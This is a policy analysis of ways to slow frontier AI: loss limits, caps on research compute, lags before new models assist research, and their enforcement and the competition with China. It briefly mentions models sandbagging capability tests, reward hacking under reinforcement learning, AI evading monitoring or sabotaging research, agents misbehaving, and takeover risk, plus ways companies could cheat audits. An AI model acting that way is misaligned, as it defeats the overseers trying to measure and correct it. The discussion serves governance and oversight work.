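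Monitoring also has drawbacks. Under the MIRI draft, foreign inspectors would work inside data centres, and companies would have to show officials the full code and training data of medium-sized runs. Secrets could leak, and governments could misuse their new powers over computing and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that continuing on the current path carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because whoever controls the first superintelligence could hold unrivalled power. That reply will mainly persuade people who already expect superintelligence soon, since anyone else would be accepting years of surveillance to prevent something they doubt would happen in that time.

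The sharpest disagreement is over whether to restrict the spread of algorithmic ideas. One commenter on the AI 2040 announcement thinks Plan A's biggest gap is that researchers could still discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter would let only vetted researchers see advanced work and make sharing it a serious crime, citing long-standing US controls on knowledge about radar and nuclear weapons.

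AI Futures Project replies that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and the companies' safety claims. It is open to stricter rules if governments have the will to adopt them and can reduce these harms. Secrecy might also undermine the treaty. Another participant points out that if American and Chinese officials watched each other's research, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could then run it secretly. The commenter who proposed the restrictions accepts that this would still be very dangerous, and values the restrictions mainly because they would delay the discovery.

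## Pauses that limit model quality or research compute

Since August 2026, companies and researchers have proposed limiting how well a model may predict text, how much of its compute a company may use to improve AI, or how recent the models that help with AI research may be. Better algorithms do not loosen these limits in the same way that they loosen a cap on training compute.

### Common limits on pretraining loss

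In November 2026, Pachocki proposed common limits under which developers would agree on a minimum pretraining loss and a concrete milestone in monitoring AI that they must reach before going below it. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers who reached the milestone would then move to a lower limit.

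*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss (log-perplexity) of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test data, which suggests that trouble might begin around there. He doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and he expects today's methods of auditing models to work less well by then. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5's was close to that. At OpenAI's pace since February 2026, loss would fall from that level to 0.70 in just over a year, compared with eight years at the earlier pace.

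Since loss depends on effective compute, A × C, the lowest permitted loss corresponds to a largest permitted effective compute, E_max. The largest permitted run is therefore

C_max = E_max / A

If a pause limits how low a model's loss can go, each gain in algorithmic efficiency shrinks the largest permitted training run by the same factor. Suppose a FLOP cap and a loss limit both allow a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on the first day, and algorithms improve 3× a year. After a year, the cap still allows 10²⁷ FLOP, but the loss limit allows only about 3.3 × 10²⁶.

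| Years since the start | Largest run under the FLOP cap | Its effective compute | Largest run under the loss limit | Its effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1× | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1× |
| 2 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 9× | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1× |
| 5 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 243× | 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1× |

The limit therefore stops improvement from pretraining, but algorithmic research, hardware progress and post-training can continue. Breaking the limit also takes less compute over time. After five years, about 1,200 H100s running for 100 days could train a model slightly beyond it, and inspectors might not find them. A loss limit continues to cap pretraining quality at companies that comply, but it is no better than a FLOP cap at stopping a secret project.

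### What loss misses

Larsen and colleagues list four weaknesses that Pachocki identifies in the idea. Loss is hard to compare between companies, is not tied to tests of particular dangerous abilities, and does not capture progress outside pretraining. The lowest loss that any model could reach is also unknown.

Losses are hard to compare across companies partly because companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. If one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.65. If losses below 0.68 were banned, only the second company would be in breach. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens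 removes the difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are not hard. Larsen and colleagues agree, and think a third party could easily build a shared test set.

Progress outside pretraining is a bigger problem. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, gives figures for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
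|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that improved o3, so a loss limit of 0.88 would have banned GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at almost identical losses.

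The first drawback Kaplan gives, according to oaoage, is that the number does not reflect progress from reinforcement learning. Developers could also shift the number through their choice of training mix or test format. A limit would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which might be the more dangerous way to make progress. A model trained this way can learn to earn its rewards in ways its developer did not intend.

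Kaplan wants above all to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, which loss does not measure directly. The counter-proposal is to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research together, with Anthropic sharing its data with OpenAI and others. These measures track that danger more directly than loss does, but developers would have to agree on how to combine them. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project worries that companies might cheat on capability tests by training models to do badly on them, though it expects auditors to catch this by fine-tuning the models on the tested tasks.

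Larsen and colleagues raise the more serious possibility that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are, that system could help build stronger ones while every company stayed within the loss limit, and the limit would not delay the capability its supporters fear most.

### Gaming the number, and limiting algorithms too

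A company can deliberately raise a model's loss without making it much less useful. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its measured loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this at once, but smaller distortions can be enough to hide a model's capability. If a model gives one token in ten only a tenth of the probability it should, its loss rises by 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would then look slightly weaker than GPT-4o.

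To catch this, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden ability. Even then they might disagree about what counts as gaming, because a company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to adopt an unusual tokenizer. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, provided nobody sabotages it.

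Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, also doubts the milestones. He says nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and he doesn't expect anyone to find out soon. If he is right, a company bound by the limit would have to wait indefinitely or accept weaker evidence. Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether developers had reached a milestone.

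Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit, because companies could amend a flawed standard more easily than start from nothing. They would favour it much more if it also restricted algorithmic progress in pretraining, which would reduce the overhang. Slower growth in A would also raise the compute needed to cheat. If algorithms improved 1.5× a year instead of 3×, breaking the limit after five years would take about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 30 times the figure in the table.

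### A cap on the share of compute spent on research

Restricting research compute slows algorithmic progress without requiring officials to judge ideas. Larsen and Dean propose that from January 2027 companies spend at most 15% of their compute on capabilities research, which they define broadly to include experiments, preparing training data, training stronger models, and running AI systems that help with any of these. The cap would therefore slow the growth of both A and C, but chips would keep getting cheaper and companies would keep buying them.

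Their website shows how an example company might reallocate its compute under a looser limit:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Enforcement would rest on "verified compute allocation disclosures". A company logs every job on its chips, with the user, chip type, hours, and the model or data involved. It converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sorts the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. About every two weeks, it publishes the totals with an estimate of the error, plus descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research. An outside auditor checks the result.

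Larsen and Dean think robust auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reports spending 15% on research might be spending 21%, or 1.4 times as much. With the research exponent of 0.4 used earlier, it would do research about 14% faster than the rule intended.

Classifying the jobs as safety or capabilities research may be harder than counting them, since much safety research also makes models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that counting everything a company does as capabilities research would be simple and hard to game. But a company would then have no reason to use its remaining compute for safety or outside access. They propose a narrower definition that leans towards overcounting and mostly ignores work that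 uses little compute. Ignoring small jobs suits a compute cap, but it doesn't prevent discoveries that take little compute, like the Transformer.

In August, AI Futures Project had suggested another way around the problem. Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results and code they would publish, with a few exceptions. Publication would remove most of the reason to disguise capabilities research as safety research, because rivals would benefit too. However, a company might then keep its best algorithms out of its safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant.

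### Where the estimate of a year comes from

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that their cap would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. They assume a start in January 2027 and a cap of 15%. The estimate also depends on how much companies now spend on capabilities research and how fast their compute is growing.

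A simple calculation gives a similar result. Cutting research's share of a company's compute from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3, but the company's total compute keeps growing. If the total grows 3.3× a year, like the world's, research compute returns to its old level after about 15 months. If it grows 5× a year, that takes 11 months. From then on, research compute grows as it would have without the cut, but 11 to 15 months later.

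The delay therefore does not grow with the length of the cap. Halving the cap to 7.5% would add only another five to seven months. The true delay could be shorter, because this check treats research compute as the only input and the cap would not set back human researchers in the same way. A cap on the absolute amount of research compute would stay effective for longer, because companies could not increase their research compute by buying more chips.

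AI Futures Project's stricter version leaves 5% for capabilities research, but the group assumes in its modelling that safety work adds as much progress as another 5% would. By the same calculation, with compute growing 3.3× a year, this spillover cuts the delay from 26 months to 19.

Larsen and Dean doubt that a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, either Plan A or Plan S, the halt that MIRI favours. AI Futures Project points out that a fixed share gains most of its time while AI is still fairly weak, although an extra month would be worth more later, when stronger models could help with safety research and the risks would be greater.

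For that reason, AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep it below perhaps 1% a month. Three companies at that level for 17 months would create a total risk of about 40%, compared with 75% at full speed. The group gives this as an example of what regulation might achieve. But an assessor's probability is a judgement, which is much harder to check than a compute share. Companies could also put pressure on the assessors, and a government could use the system against a company it disliked.

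Some evidence suggests that research compute is worth limiting. METR credits AI with about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and the extra chips account for part of the acceleration. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles the output of labour, progress speeds up 1.46×, and if the company also doubles its research compute, progress speeds up 2×. A cap that prevented the increase in compute would hold the speedup to 1.46×.

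### Letting only older models assist research

A different rule targets the first step. AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months ago to carry out or assist AI research. This would directly slow only the growth in AI assistance. It would not restrict human researchers, experiment compute or training runs, and companies could sell their newest models to the public before using them in their own research.

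How much this slows research depends on how fast AI assistants are improving. Suppose their contribution to researchers' output doubles every d months. With a lag of ℓ months, researchers get a fraction 2^(−ℓ/d) of the help they would otherwise have:

| Lag | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 60 days | 89% | 80% | 63% |
| 9 months | 59% | 35% | 13% |

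The rule is most restrictive when AI is accelerating its own development, which is when its supporters most want to slow down. People who doubt that such acceleration will happen lose little by accepting the rule. It would also delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

Anthropic has adopted a much weaker version. Dario Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated 60-day and 14-day waits using AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37. The delays are longer than the waits because slower research also postpones the next AI model.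 They are still shorter than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for, because researchers can keep using the best model they are allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

Extending the same pattern to nine months gives a delay of roughly 15 to 19 months. Nine months is much longer than the waits that Gould and Bostock tested, and the estimate depends on every assumption in a model of events that have not happened.

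elifland and romeo rate compute caps as similarly good or slightly better than lags, and would ideally combine them. The cap slows research immediately, while the lag matters more as AI takes over more of the work. They also consider a freeze, which sets a fixed capability level above which no model may assist research. A lag lets the permitted models improve every month, so a freeze would hold for longer.

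An auditor enforcing a lag has to know what each model is being used for. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, lists ways to cheat. A company could run a new model on chips the auditor can't see, pass research off as customer use, or rent a newer model from a rival. To check for these, the auditor needs a full inventory of chips and an account of how the company uses them, which are nearly the same records that a compute cap requires. Lifland argues that almost every pacing proposal needs such records, because a company can break nearly any rule by using hidden chips.

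Some of the groundwork exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a first snapshot of how the company allocates compute, and reports how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee its agents. These figures are self-reported, which falls short of an audit, but Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor them from inside the company.

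### The objection about foreign competitors

If the United States imposed any of these limits alone, Chinese companies could keep going. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. It concludes that the United States could slow down alone for at most about a year, and could speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent. It hopes that China would want to slow down too, and that the slowdown would give American companies time to protect their models against theft.

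Forethought's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives a more optimistic answer. Parrack thinks the main American advantage is in chips, with about nine times China's total computing power, rather than in a research lead of a few months. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates makes its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. This implies an exponent for compute of about 0.5. With a more cautious exponent of 0.4, research would be 1.65 times as fast.

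The American company could therefore match its rival's research compute with about 29% of what it now uses. If both companies currently spend 64% of their compute on capabilities research, the American one would need to spend only 18% to match its rival. The proposed 15% cap is slightly lower than that, and would make the American company's research about 10% slower than its rival's. On these figures, the American lead would shrink slowly, although distillation and stolen algorithms could still help the Chinese company.

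Parrack adds that a sprint may not be much faster. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and had to notify over 100 organisations that its agents had misbehaved. The United States could also use the chips it saved for other things. If China used half its compute for research and one American company matched that, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI across its economy and armed forces. If three companies each matched it, the figure would be 15.

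The argument is weaker if China pools its chips in a single project, an objection Parrack considers. If four American companies shared the nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have 2.25 times China's total compute. Each would still have the larger research programme without a cap, but a 15% cap would leave it with only about half the research compute of a Chinese project that devoted 64% of its compute to research. The United States would have to loosen the cap or let its companies pool their research as well. Parrack also considers what would happen if export controls failed, since the whole argument depends on China staying short of chips.

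Extra chips help less under the other two rules. A nine-month lag is longer than the American lead, so American researchers would work with weaker AI assistants than their Chinese rivals and would need their extra compute to make up for it. Under a loss limit, American companies could not use more chips to pretrain a better model. A Chinese developer outside the agreement could go past the limit as soon as it caught up.
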